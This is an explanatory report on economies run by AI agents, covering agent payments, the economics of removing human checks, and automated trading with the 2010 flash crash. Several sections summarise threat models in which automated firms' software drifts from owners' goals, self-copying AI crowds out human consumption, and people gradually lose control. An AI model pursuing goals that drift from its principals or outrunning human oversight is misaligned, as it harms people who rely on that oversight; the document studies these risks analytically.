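# Economies run by AI agents: whether institutions could exclude people on speed and cost, and who would be accountable

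## What is an economy run by AI agents?

An economy run by AI agents is one in which software makes most of the routine decisions people now make when they buy, sell, hire, lend or issue permits. No country has such an economy, but programs already trade shares, set hotel room prices, answer customers and, since about 2025, pay for things themselves. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about what will happen as these systems become more connected. Some expect competition to push people out because human decisions are slow and expensive.

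### Agents, principals and institutions

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, and can pay, sign, order or write code without a person approving each step. A chatbot that only recommends hotels becomes an agent in this sense when it is given a payment card and permission to book. The instructions can be very broad. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists, gives the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The agent would have to work out what to stock, whom to pay and what to charge.

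A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Economists used the term long before AI, for instance for a homeowner who hires an estate agent. They recognised that no contract covers every situation, so the agent has to decide what to do in the others and does not always do what the principal would have wanted. Hadfield and Koh see the same problem between developers and their AI systems. Developers can only partly specify the goal they train a system towards, and afterwards they cannot be sure what it is optimising.

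It is also not always obvious who an agent's principal is. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, reports that researchers at MIT distinguish "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shopping platform lends to its visitors, from "bring-your-own" agents, which shoppers control and take from site to site. Both may look like helpful assistants to the shopper, but the platform has reason to steer its own agent towards its own products, and for practical purposes it is that agent's principal.

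Agents can work in three kinds of institution. A market is a set of rules and places for trading, such as a street market or a stock exchange. A firm is an organisation that produces or sells something under one management. It is usually a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A public body, such as a tax office or a planning department, uses powers that the law gives it, and the people who deal with it can rarely go elsewhere.

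An institution is agent-run when AI agents make its routine decisions, though people may still own it, work in it or deal with it. It is agent-only when people cannot in practice take part as decision-makers or counterparties, even if no rule forbids it. People may drop out because they react too slowly (exclusion by speed), because their involvement makes the price uncompetitive (exclusion by cost), or because the rules and interfaces admit only software (exclusion by design). An agent-only institution can still have human owners. For example, a fund may belong to a hundred thousand pensioners even though no person could do its trading.

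### Five roles that people hold

People now hold five roles in almost any institution: owner, decision-maker, worker, counterparty and overseer. In a family-owned hotel, for example, the family keeps the profit and bears the loss. A manager decides what a room costs, whom to hire and which laundry gets the contract. Receptionists and cleaners do the work. Guests and suppliers are the counterparties, who deal with the hotel from outside and can refuse its terms. The overseers include the accountant who checks the books and the fire inspector from the council. One person can hold several of these roles at once.

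Each role can disappear while the others stay. If the hotel buys software that sets room rates, the manager loses a decision, but the receptionists may notice nothing. If an agent takes over the phone and the check-in desk, the receptionists lose their jobs while the manager still sets prices. Guests who send an agent to book still use the room, but they no longer compare, haggle or walk away, because two programs make the deal. The overseer's role can shrink without anyone abolishing it. A rate that changes every ten minutes changes more than 52,000 times a year, so an accountant who used to read the price list will now read a sample.

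Ownership can outlast the rest, because a family can own a hotel without working in it. But owners who no longer understand how the hotel runs, and who could not replace the agents if they wanted to, have little more than a claim on the profit.

Losing a role to an AI agent is not always harmful. Few people would fight to keep the night shift at a hotel reception desk, and a guest may be glad never to compare room rates again. Whether a loss does harm depends on which role goes, whether the people who lose it have other roles, and whether anybody can reverse the change.

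### The loop, and what accountability consists of

Engineers and lawyers describe human control over an automated decision in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision, as when a hotel manager confirms every new room rate before guests see it. With a human on the loop, rates change automatically while the manager watches and can step in. With humans out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the changes. The terms apply to individual decisions rather than whole institutions, so one hotel can keep a person in the loop for dismissals, on the loop for prices and out of the loop for ordering soap.

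Accountability is a separate matter, since a person can be accountable for a decision they didn't make, as employers often are. Suppose a guest's agent books a hotel for July when the guest wanted June, and the hotel refuses a refund. Someone is accountable for the mistake if the guest can identify them, and if they have to explain what happened, have to compensate the guest, and can be sanctioned, for example by a fine, dismissal or the loss of a licence. Some of these conditions can easily be met without the others. An insurer may pay without explaining anything. A complete log of the agent's steps may show what went wrong but leave the guest without compensation. A company with no money may be easy to identify and willing to explain the mistake, but unable to pay.

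When a person buys something, the law can start with that person in deciding who is responsible. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarises research Visa commissioned with the data firm Artemis, lists four parties that might be responsible when an AI agent buys the wrong thing or a malicious prompt redirects its spending: the person who delegated the task, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, and the merchant. Visa does not choose among them, and adds that clear legal precedents may not exist yet.

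Card companies have begun to provide some of the four parts themselves. PYMNTS's trade-press survey *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* reports that Mastercard now keeps a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, and that American Express promises to stand behind purchases by agents registered with it. The first measure helps with identification and explanation and the second with compensation, but neither provides a sanction.

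### Designed or emergent, open or sealed

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. Although the name suggests a closed system, the term covers economies with any degree of separation, and the paper sorts them along two axes.

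Agent economies vary in their origin and permeability. Someone may build an agent economy for a purpose such as safe experimentation, or it may emerge as a by-product when many people and companies adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how freely goods, money and influence pass between the agents' economy and the human economy around it.

| | Sealed off | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | A trial market where agents trade with play money | A market with its own agent currency, which people can exchange for ordinary money under supervision |
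| **Emergent** | Agents trading in ways that people find impractical to join, though nobody planned to keep them out | Agents buying and selling in the ordinary economy |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a large agent economy that nobody designed and that is wide open to the human one, unless somebody intervenes. At the extreme, this is AI agents taking part in the existing economy. They expect this because no single actor controls how permeable the boundary between the two economies is. If one hotel refused bookings by agents, its guests would book elsewhere and the boundary would be just as permeable. They would prefer a designed economy with some insulation, so that a crash among agents does not immediately spread to everybody else, and they want safeguards in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and real-time human oversight will often be impossible.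 They do not want to seal the agent economy off completely, since it would be useless if it could deliver nothing to people. Their paper offers a framework and a forecast, without measurements to support them.

A market can be highly permeable even if no person takes part in it. Agents could trade with one another too quickly for any person to join, while the prices they agree on determine what everyone pays for electricity.

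### How agents transact today

In the simplest arrangement, a buyer's assistant agent and a seller's service agent exchange messages until they reach a deal or give up. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One yields because its user cares less about this booking, and the other pays it for the concession. The assistant that yielded then spends the money on something its user wants more. Nothing this elaborate is common yet. Many assistants still click and type their way through websites made for people, and sellers do not always allow them. LaMontagne reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon.

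Two agents need shared protocols, which are agreed message formats, to deal with each other directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to find and use outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) gives them a standard way to talk to each other. Shopping protocols build on these. *How does agentic commerce work*, an explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes UCP, which lets an agent read a shop's current catalogue and use the customer's loyalty benefits. OpenAI and the payments firm Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 so that an agent could complete a purchase inside ChatGPT while the shop remained the legal seller. In March 2026 OpenAI narrowed the protocol to finding products and left more of the checkout to the merchants.

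Visa divides payments by AI agents into "macro" commerce, where an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for a person and an ordinary card will do, and "micro" commerce, where one program pays another a few cents for data or computing time. Cards work badly for these small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Stripe's standard American online rate of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, which on a 30-cent payment would come to more than the payment itself.

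The most widely used alternative is x402, named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. When an agent requests something, such as a weather forecast, the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer the price in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays the ledger's fee. The server then releases the forecast. The process can run without a person, but CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that many wallets still require a person's approval for the payment.

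It is hard to say how much of this goes on. Merit Systems, a company that indexes these payments, counts 185.9 million x402 payments since the start in its *State of Agentic Commerce July 2026* (2026). For *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, that the blockchain Base recorded over 280 days to June 2026. They traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went next. In 21 per cent of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed circle. In another 64 per cent, payer and payee belonged to one linked group of wallets, which may be fraud or a platform's own bookkeeping. Independent trade came to at most $20.3 million, and the researchers could follow only $187,861 of that to a service they could name. Because facilitators pay the fees, anyone can inflate the count at almost no cost.

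The raw number of payments is nearly useless as a measure of adoption. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days to August 2026, worth $639,049, or about five and a half cents each. They verified that the payments took place, but not that buyers and sellers were unrelated, and their data show five sellers for every buyer, which is unusual for a market. The size of the payments does explain why human approval is dropped here first. Ten seconds spent approving a payment costs about eight cents for someone paid $30 an hour, which is more than the average payment.

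The consumer figures are larger, but they can include purchases that a person requested and software completed. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, reported 300 million transactions through its AI Pay product by May 2026, including coffee and cinema tickets that people ordered by voice. Few public counts exist for card purchases. Visa (2025) reported "hundreds" of completed purchases by agents that December, and by October 2026 it had nearly 50 AI partners in production, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* cites figures from the software company Salesforce that one in five shoppers begin their search in an AI tool and about 8 per cent have ever let an agent buy for them. Automated shopping agents still place far fewer orders than people do, according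 to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), which reports on this year's Cyber Monday, when Americans spent $15.6 billion online.

Could competition on speed and cost stop people from making decisions or doing business in institutions run by AI agents? Who would be accountable when such an institution causes harm that no person decided on?

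## How could speed and cost push people out of an institution?

Several writers have argued that ordinary business decisions could push people out of an institution, even if each decision looked sensible to the firm that made it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made an early version of this argument in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex.

### Companies that stop needing people

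Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, the people involved have their own purposes. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and the customer is a mother who drives her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, each time to make more money. A fund run by another algorithm buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The company is more profitable than ever, but people are no longer its workers, decision-makers, owners or customers.

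Alexander himself doubted the last steps. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to people or to companies that did, so all demand should trace back to people. People also put up the first capital, so any chain of funds should end with human owners. He could imagine this failing only by accident. For example, a steel company might trade steel for a robot company's mining robots, and the two could keep trading even if nobody wanted either product.

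Economists have since built a model in which something like this accident is enough to push people out. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Ely and Szentes (2023), who treat AI as a machine that can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than others. If the market cannot perfectly distinguish them from well-behaved machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, all activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends on this failure to distinguish them, because a buyer who could identify the mutants would stop paying for them.

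In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) told a similar story about a whole group of companies, the "production web". They buy software that advises managers and soon does the managing. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another because they close deals faster. To avoid waiting for banks, they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they relied on. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can easily show in court that the companies do harm. Eventually the companies use up farmland and drinking water that people need to survive.

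Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The story ended the same way each time. Critch thinks competition to produce more leads to the same outcome even when the details change, much as a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Making one company's software safe would therefore change little if its rivals kept competing in this way.

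In this story, competition alone could put managers out of work, but people would run out of water only if the software's goals also drifted away from what the owners want and the owners failed to correct them. Otherwise an automated company would go on serving its shareholders, who need water too. Competition could cause part of the drift. A board that meets its automated chief executive every week may find that the meetings slow the company down, and drop them because rival boards have, even though all the boards might prefer to keep meeting.

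Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a human expert needs years of training and cannot be copied, whereas a firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay minimum wages, social contributions and the costs of safety rules for people, but few equivalents for software. Once a task looks likely to be automated, fewer people train for it and fewer firms pay to train them, which makes automating it more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that firms with strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage, though this is a forecast and they do not estimate how large the disadvantage would be.

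### When the checker sets the pace

The disadvantage of keeping a person in the process could grow as agents get faster. Suppose an agent drafts a supplier contract in 6 minutes and a person checks it in 30, so the job takes 36 minutes. If a new model drafted the contract ten times as fast, in 36 seconds, the job would take 30.6 minutes, only 15 per cent less. Even if drafting took no time, the job would still take 30 minutes.

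With the old model, a rival that skipped the check took 6 minutes instead of 36, so it was six times as fast. With the new model, it takes 0.6 minutes instead of 30.6, so it is 51 times as fast. The check still takes half an hour, but skipping it gives the rival a larger relative advantage as the agent gets faster.

Whether the delay matters depends on the deadline. A firm won't lose a laundry contract by answering half an hour late. But if an offer lapses after one minute, the firm with the human checker never gets the deal. Hiring more checkers would not help, because each check would still take too long. This is exclusion by speed alone, and automated share trading is the obvious place to look for it.

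Where customers can wait for a check, a firm can keep up with a fast agent by hiring more people. An agent that finishes a contract every 36 seconds produces 100 an hour. If each person can check two an hour, the firm needs 50 people, who cost $3,000 an hour at $60 each. That expense would lead most firms to start asking which contracts really need a check.

### When a check pays for itself

A firm that cares only about profit will keep a check if

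**probability of an error × share of errors caught × loss the firm bears > price of the check**

If a person paid $60 an hour takes half an hour to check a contract, the check costs $30. If the agent gets 2 per cent of contracts wrong and the checker catches 70 per cent of those errors, a check prevents a loss 1.4 per cent of the time. The check therefore breaks even when an error would lose the firm about $2,143. If the loss would be $1,000, the check saves $14 on average and the firm drops it, but at $5,000 it saves $70 and the firm keeps it.

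| Case (illustrative) | Error rate | Share caught | Loss to the firm | Saving per check | $30 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | 2% | 70% | $1,000 | $14.00 | Dropped |
| Large loss | 2% | 70% | $5,000 | $70.00 | Kept |
| Better agent | 0.5% | 70% | $5,000 | $17.50 | Dropped |
| Tired checker | 2% | 25% | $5,000 | $25.00 | Dropped |

In the "better agent" row, people can lose the checking job because the software has improved, which may be reasonable. In the "tired checker" row, which is more worrying, people get worse at checking because they have too much to read or have stopped doing the work themselves. The firm then has a reason to drop the check even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

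The firm counts only the losses it bears. Suppose a bad contract does $5,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $1,000 and its suppliers and customers pay the rest. The check costs $30 and would prevent $70 of damage on average, so it would benefit society as a whole. But it saves the firm only $14, so the firm drops it, gaining $16 per contract while everyone else loses $56. A competitor that keeps the check out of conscience has costs $16 higher and loses the work if price decides who gets it. Economists call the $56 an externality. Liability rules determine how much of it the firm has to pay.

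A firm can also check only some contracts. Suppose the agent can mark the riskiest tenth of its contracts, and that tenth contains 80 per cent of the errors. Then 16 per cent of the marked contracts are wrong, and checking one saves $112 even if an error costs only $1,000. Checking any other contract saves about $3. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) that supports this kind of division. In a fact-checking task, letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough came close to the best possible arrangement. So cost need not push people out altogether. They may still check a tenth of the contracts, though the agent they are supposed to be checking would choose which ones.

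It is not certain that a person should have the last word on those cases. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which each decision-maker in a chain can correct errors or introduce new ones, and those who correct many errors for each new one they introduce should come last. Hadfield and Koh think this usually puts a person last today, but they see no reason why it always would.

The formula also treats errors as independent, but thousands of copies of one agent may all make the same mistake on the same day. A firm that has dropped its checks because the average loss is small could still go bankrupt from one day's errors.

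### How fast the agent's side gets cheaper

The price of the agent's work is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. The decline is fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, at 66 per cent a quarter, and slows to 32 per cent two years later.

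Suppose the agent's share of the contract costs $3 and follows the average trend. It falls to 23 cents after a year and less than 2 cents after two, while the check still costs $30. The firm with a checker now pays just over $30 instead of $33, and its rival pays less than 2 cents instead of $3. The gap is still $30, so cheaper AI does not in itself make the check add more to the firm's costs. But it does let agents take on smaller jobs. A job worth 50 cents to the customer was not worth doing when the agent cost $3, even without a check, but it is when the agent costs 2 cents. Some agent-only markets may therefore start without people, so nobody would ever lose a place in them.

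Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study by Gundlach and colleagues, also found that the price of a given level of performance fell rapidly, but the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose because newer models are larger and do more. So a firm that always buys the best agent may not see its bill fall.

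In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, so people's capacity to check work becomes the limit on growth. If firms deploy unchecked work anyway, they expect a "Hollow Economy", in which output seems useful by whatever measure people apply but isn't. Software may be the first example. MIT Sloan, the business school where Catalini works, notes in an article about the paper that AI already produces more code than any individual can realistically review line by line, and that companies often ship it anyway.

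### Where the firm ends

Speed and cost could also change which firms exist. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy everything from one another on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and make sure the supplier keeps to it. When these transaction costs exceed the cost of organising the work internally, a firm does the work itself. The cost of organising rises as a firm grows, which limits how large it can get.

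Agents might change this balance for a hotel's laundry, for example. Suppose washing the sheets in-house costs $5,000 a month, including $500 for the manager's time spent on rotas and supervision. An outside laundry charges $4,700, but comparing quotes and chasing late deliveries would take another $500 of the manager's time. Washing in-house is $200 cheaper. Then an agent takes over dealing with outside suppliers for $50, the total cost of using an outside laundry drops to $4,750, and the hotel closes its own. If agents can also do the rotas and supervision for $50, the in-house cost falls to $4,550 and the hotel reopens its laundry.

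Agents could make firms smaller or larger, depending on whether they do more to cut the cost of dealing with outsiders or the cost of running a large organisation. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's survey, considers how firms could shrink. A car maker whose agents can search, negotiate and measure cheaply could write much deeper contracts and buy more from outsiders. Hadfield and Koh concentrate on how firms could grow. People can pass on only some of what they know, and most would rather not work, so large firms spend a lot on communication and monitoring. Agents share information almost instantly, and developers may be able to train them not to shirk. Agents also generate data as they work, which a firm can use to improve every copy it runs, so the largest firm may learn fastest. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023)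 in which falling organisational costs bring a sudden switch from many specialised firms to a few large ones spread across many industries.

The manager's $500 of work disappears whether the laundry is done in-house or contracted out. Agents cut transaction and coordination costs, which include the pay of buyers, sales representatives and much of middle management. If markets became more concentrated, people who might have owned a small firm would also find fewer markets where one could survive. Hadfield and Koh note that concentration need not raise prices, because a large firm does not always have market power.

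### What has to be true

The argument depends on agents being reliable enough, rivals being free to drop people, customers not minding the change, and others bearing part of the losses from errors. Each condition supports a different part of the argument, which weakens if that condition fails.

Reliability is still a problem for AI agents in office work, but a firm can profit from an agent that is worse than an employee. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a test of six models on its own work tasks, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Suppose a person takes two hours per task at $60 an hour and gets 1 per cent of tasks wrong, while an agent costs $3 per task and gets 5 per cent wrong. If each error costs the firm $1,000, the average cost per task is $130 for the person and $53 for the agent. If each error costs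 $10,000, the person is cheaper, at $220 against $503. Reliability therefore protects people mainly where mistakes are expensive for the firm.

Physical work can keep people in an institution as workers after they have stopped deciding anything. A hotel still needs someone to make the beds, but an agent can write the cleaners' rota, order their supplies and decide how many of them to employ. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the physical parts of scientific research to have advanced less by 2030 than the digital parts, and expects this to create strong incentives to remove the bottleneck. Alexander and Critch both had to add robots to their stories to remove the workers.

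Competitors often can't drop people. The law may require a licensed person to sign, and if every competitor must pay for the same $30 check, nobody gains by skipping it. Bryan thinks such obstacles will delay the effects of agents by many years. He ranks getting partners, customers and regulators to permit what an agent does as the hardest part of using one. He gives the example of a farmer in 1885, who could foresee electric light in the kitchen and a car for the trip to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, which had to wait for new ploughs, mechanics, grain silos, power grids and national standards. Agents might draft a 20,000-page contract that covers every contingency, but Bryan asks who would sign it, and whether that person should be liable for something nobody can read.

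This is a good argument about timing but a weaker one about the eventual outcome, since farms did eventually adopt tractors. Rules can also give way to the pressure they were meant to resist. In one of Critch's stories, regulators demand regular reports from the automated companies, a few countries relax the demand to attract business, and the stricter countries follow or fall behind. That is more plausible for software companies than for hotels, which can't move to another country.

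Customers may pay extra to be served by people. If guests will pay $5 more a night for a human receptionist, a hotel with 50 occupied rooms takes in another $250, which could cover the night shift. A hotel with 30 occupied rooms takes in another $150, which probably could not. The premium keeps people in roles that customers can see and care about. Guests do not know whether a person chose the laundry service, and a steel mill buying ore has no reason to care who sold it. Most trade in the production web is, like the ore sale, between businesses. Customers also need money to pay the premium, and many earn it from jobs that agents could do.

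The last premise is the easiest to change by law. If the firm in the example had to pay the full $5,000 for a bad contract, it would keep the checker even if no rule required one. But it would also look for a cheaper way to catch the same errors, and would replace the person with a second agent that could do so for $1. Liability therefore keeps people involved only while they are a cost-effective way to prevent harm.

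### Would there always be work for people?

Economists have an older reason to doubt that people could become useless to an economy. Even if AI does everything better, computing power is scarce, so it is best used where its advantage is largest. Suppose a chip can review 20 contracts or write 100 letters in an hour, while a person can review 1 contract or write 10 letters. If the chip switches from letters to contracts for an hour, it reviews 20 contracts, and the ten people who take over the letters give up only 10 reviews. The economy gets the same number of letters and 10 more reviews. This is comparative advantage, which also explains why a rich country buys goods from a poor one even when it could make them more efficiently itself.

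The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay a decent wage. The chip writes ten letters in six minutes, so nobody will pay a person more for an hour of letter writing than the chip costs for six minutes. If the chip rents for $4 an hour, the most a person can earn is 40 cents an hour. If scarcity pushes the rent to $600, the limit is $60. The dispute is therefore about whether computing will become more expensive faster than it becomes more productive. So far it hasn't. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, yet the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year.

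Comparative advantage also assumes that dividing the work costs nothing. If passing the letters to a person, waiting for the letters to come back and checking them costs more than the chip time saved, the gain disappears. The theory is also only about people as workers, so an economy could have plenty of work for people and still leave every decision to agents.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that are often confused. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer, through shares, state payments or a basic income, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic necessities even as the economy grows. This could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if markets stopped maintaining supply chains that only people need. In the comparative-advantage argument, scarcity supports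 wages, but here it hurts people because computing uses electricity and land that they need to live.

Kulveit and colleagues think markets have served people reasonably well because markets depended on people's work and spending. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of US spending, and for over a century labour has received around 60 per cent of the country's income. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. If nobody did, they could still own shares or vote for government payments, but those payments would depend on governments that no longer relied on their taxes.

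Rising wages would not rule out a later collapse. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last of them. The model assumes that all tasks will be automated by a fixed date. Wages might not collapse if some work stays with people because it is physical or because customers want a person to do it.

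## Have people already been pushed out of any market?

People have been pushed out of some jobs in securities trading. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled the large majority of trades in shares, futures and currencies. Software now does nearly all of that work, and firms switched to it long before language models existed. People still own the shares and the trading firms, and they still write the rules. Automated trading is the clearest precedent for exclusion by speed, and regulators have investigated its worst failures in unusual detail.

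### How software took over the quoting

A market-maker offers to buy and to sell the same thing at slightly different prices, so that others can trade at once instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. It might offer to buy a share at $99.99 and sell one at $100.01. The two-cent difference, called the spread, pays for the service and for the risk that the price moves between the market-maker's trades. On trading floors, people shouted or signalled these prices to one another.

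Exchanges then moved to electronic order books, in which a computer lists all outstanding offers and matches each new order with the best-priced one, or the earliest if several have the same price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 research review, describes how high-frequency trading firms, whose software sends and cancels orders in fractions of a second, had taken over market-making on most venues by the late 2000s. Outsiders benefited, because algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, agree that trading became cheaper, but note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

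Exchanges didn't have to ban people from quoting prices. The order book gave priority to whoever came first, a rule that dates from the trading floor, and computers applied it far more strictly than people had. Slow quoting became unprofitable because faster traders could trade against outdated quotes in the instant after news.

### Racing for an out-of-date price

When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, funds that track the index are briefly still on offer elsewhere at the old price. Trading firms rush to buy them, while the market-makers who posted the old prices rush to cancel their offers. This is called a latency race, where latency is the delay between an event and the reaction to it.

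In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that the race for speed comes from the design of the exchange. Exchanges handle orders one at a time, so whoever is first can profit even from news that everyone sees at the same moment. Suppose six equally fast firms follow a share, and one of them, the market-maker, offers to buy at one cent below the share's value and sell at one cent above. It earns a cent on each of nine ordinary trades, and then news moves the value by ten cents. If a rival reaches the old quote first, the market-maker loses nine cents. It cancels in time only once in six races, so it loses 7.5 cents on average and keeps 1.5 cents. Each of the other five firms wins one race in six, also making 1.5 cents on average. The nine cents that customers paid all go to the firms as a reward for speed.

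A market-maker who is always too slow to cancel loses the full nine cents every time and is left with nothing, even before paying salaries. Fast firms also keep less than the example suggests, because they must spend on speed to keep up with their rivals. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links, undersea cables and sites on exchange rooftops as examples of this spending. Cramton and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with auctions held, for instance, every tenth of a second.

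For years nobody could say how much money was at stake, because ordinary market data leave out the orders that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the failed attempts. These are their main results, mostly for the 100 largest companies:

| Measure | Result |
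|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, about one a minute |
| Winner's usual lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most active firms | 82% |
| Cost to investors | About 0.5 basis points of the value traded |
| Fall in the cost of trading if races ended | 17% |

A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, so the races cost an investor about 50p on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues put the worldwide total for shares at around $5 billion a year, but they extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange. Races probably happen outside London too. *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, a 2026 study of Chicago futures data, found orders arriving within microseconds of one another and treats races as the leading explanation, although it cannot confirm this because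 the public data leave out failed orders.

A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen, which is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin. Training or higher pay could not close that gap. Most trading software also loses these races. Firms outside the top six won only 18 per cent of them but supplied 58 per cent of the offers that the winners took. These firms still traded, but were often on the losing side when the price moved.

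An ordinary investor can still buy a share by hand, and probably pays less for the trade than in the days of the trading floor. But people have lost the business of quoting prices from moment to moment, which only agents now do.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the most famous failure of this system in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Investors were nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk by 55 per cent since the morning.

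At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it held. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

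High-frequency firms were probably among the first buyers, and they built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell about 3 per cent. Their buying and selling raised trading volume, so the program, which sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, sold faster. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program sells 1,800 in the next. If 40,000 change hands, it sells 3,600, even if the extra trades are only the same contracts being resold.

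That is roughly what happened next. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and when trading resumed the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, and sold more than half of its contracts after the price had stopped falling.

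By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, because some traders had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares against them. At about 2:45 many market-makers' systems paused, by design, so that people could judge the situation. They had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had occurred. A significant number left the market altogether. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

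With so few real offers left, some orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market-makers post to meet a duty to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, but by then more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, had taken place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all of those trades.

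The report did not name the seller, but a New York Times article, quoted at length in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. Barclays Capital had supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings. Officials would not say whether they were investigating the company. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

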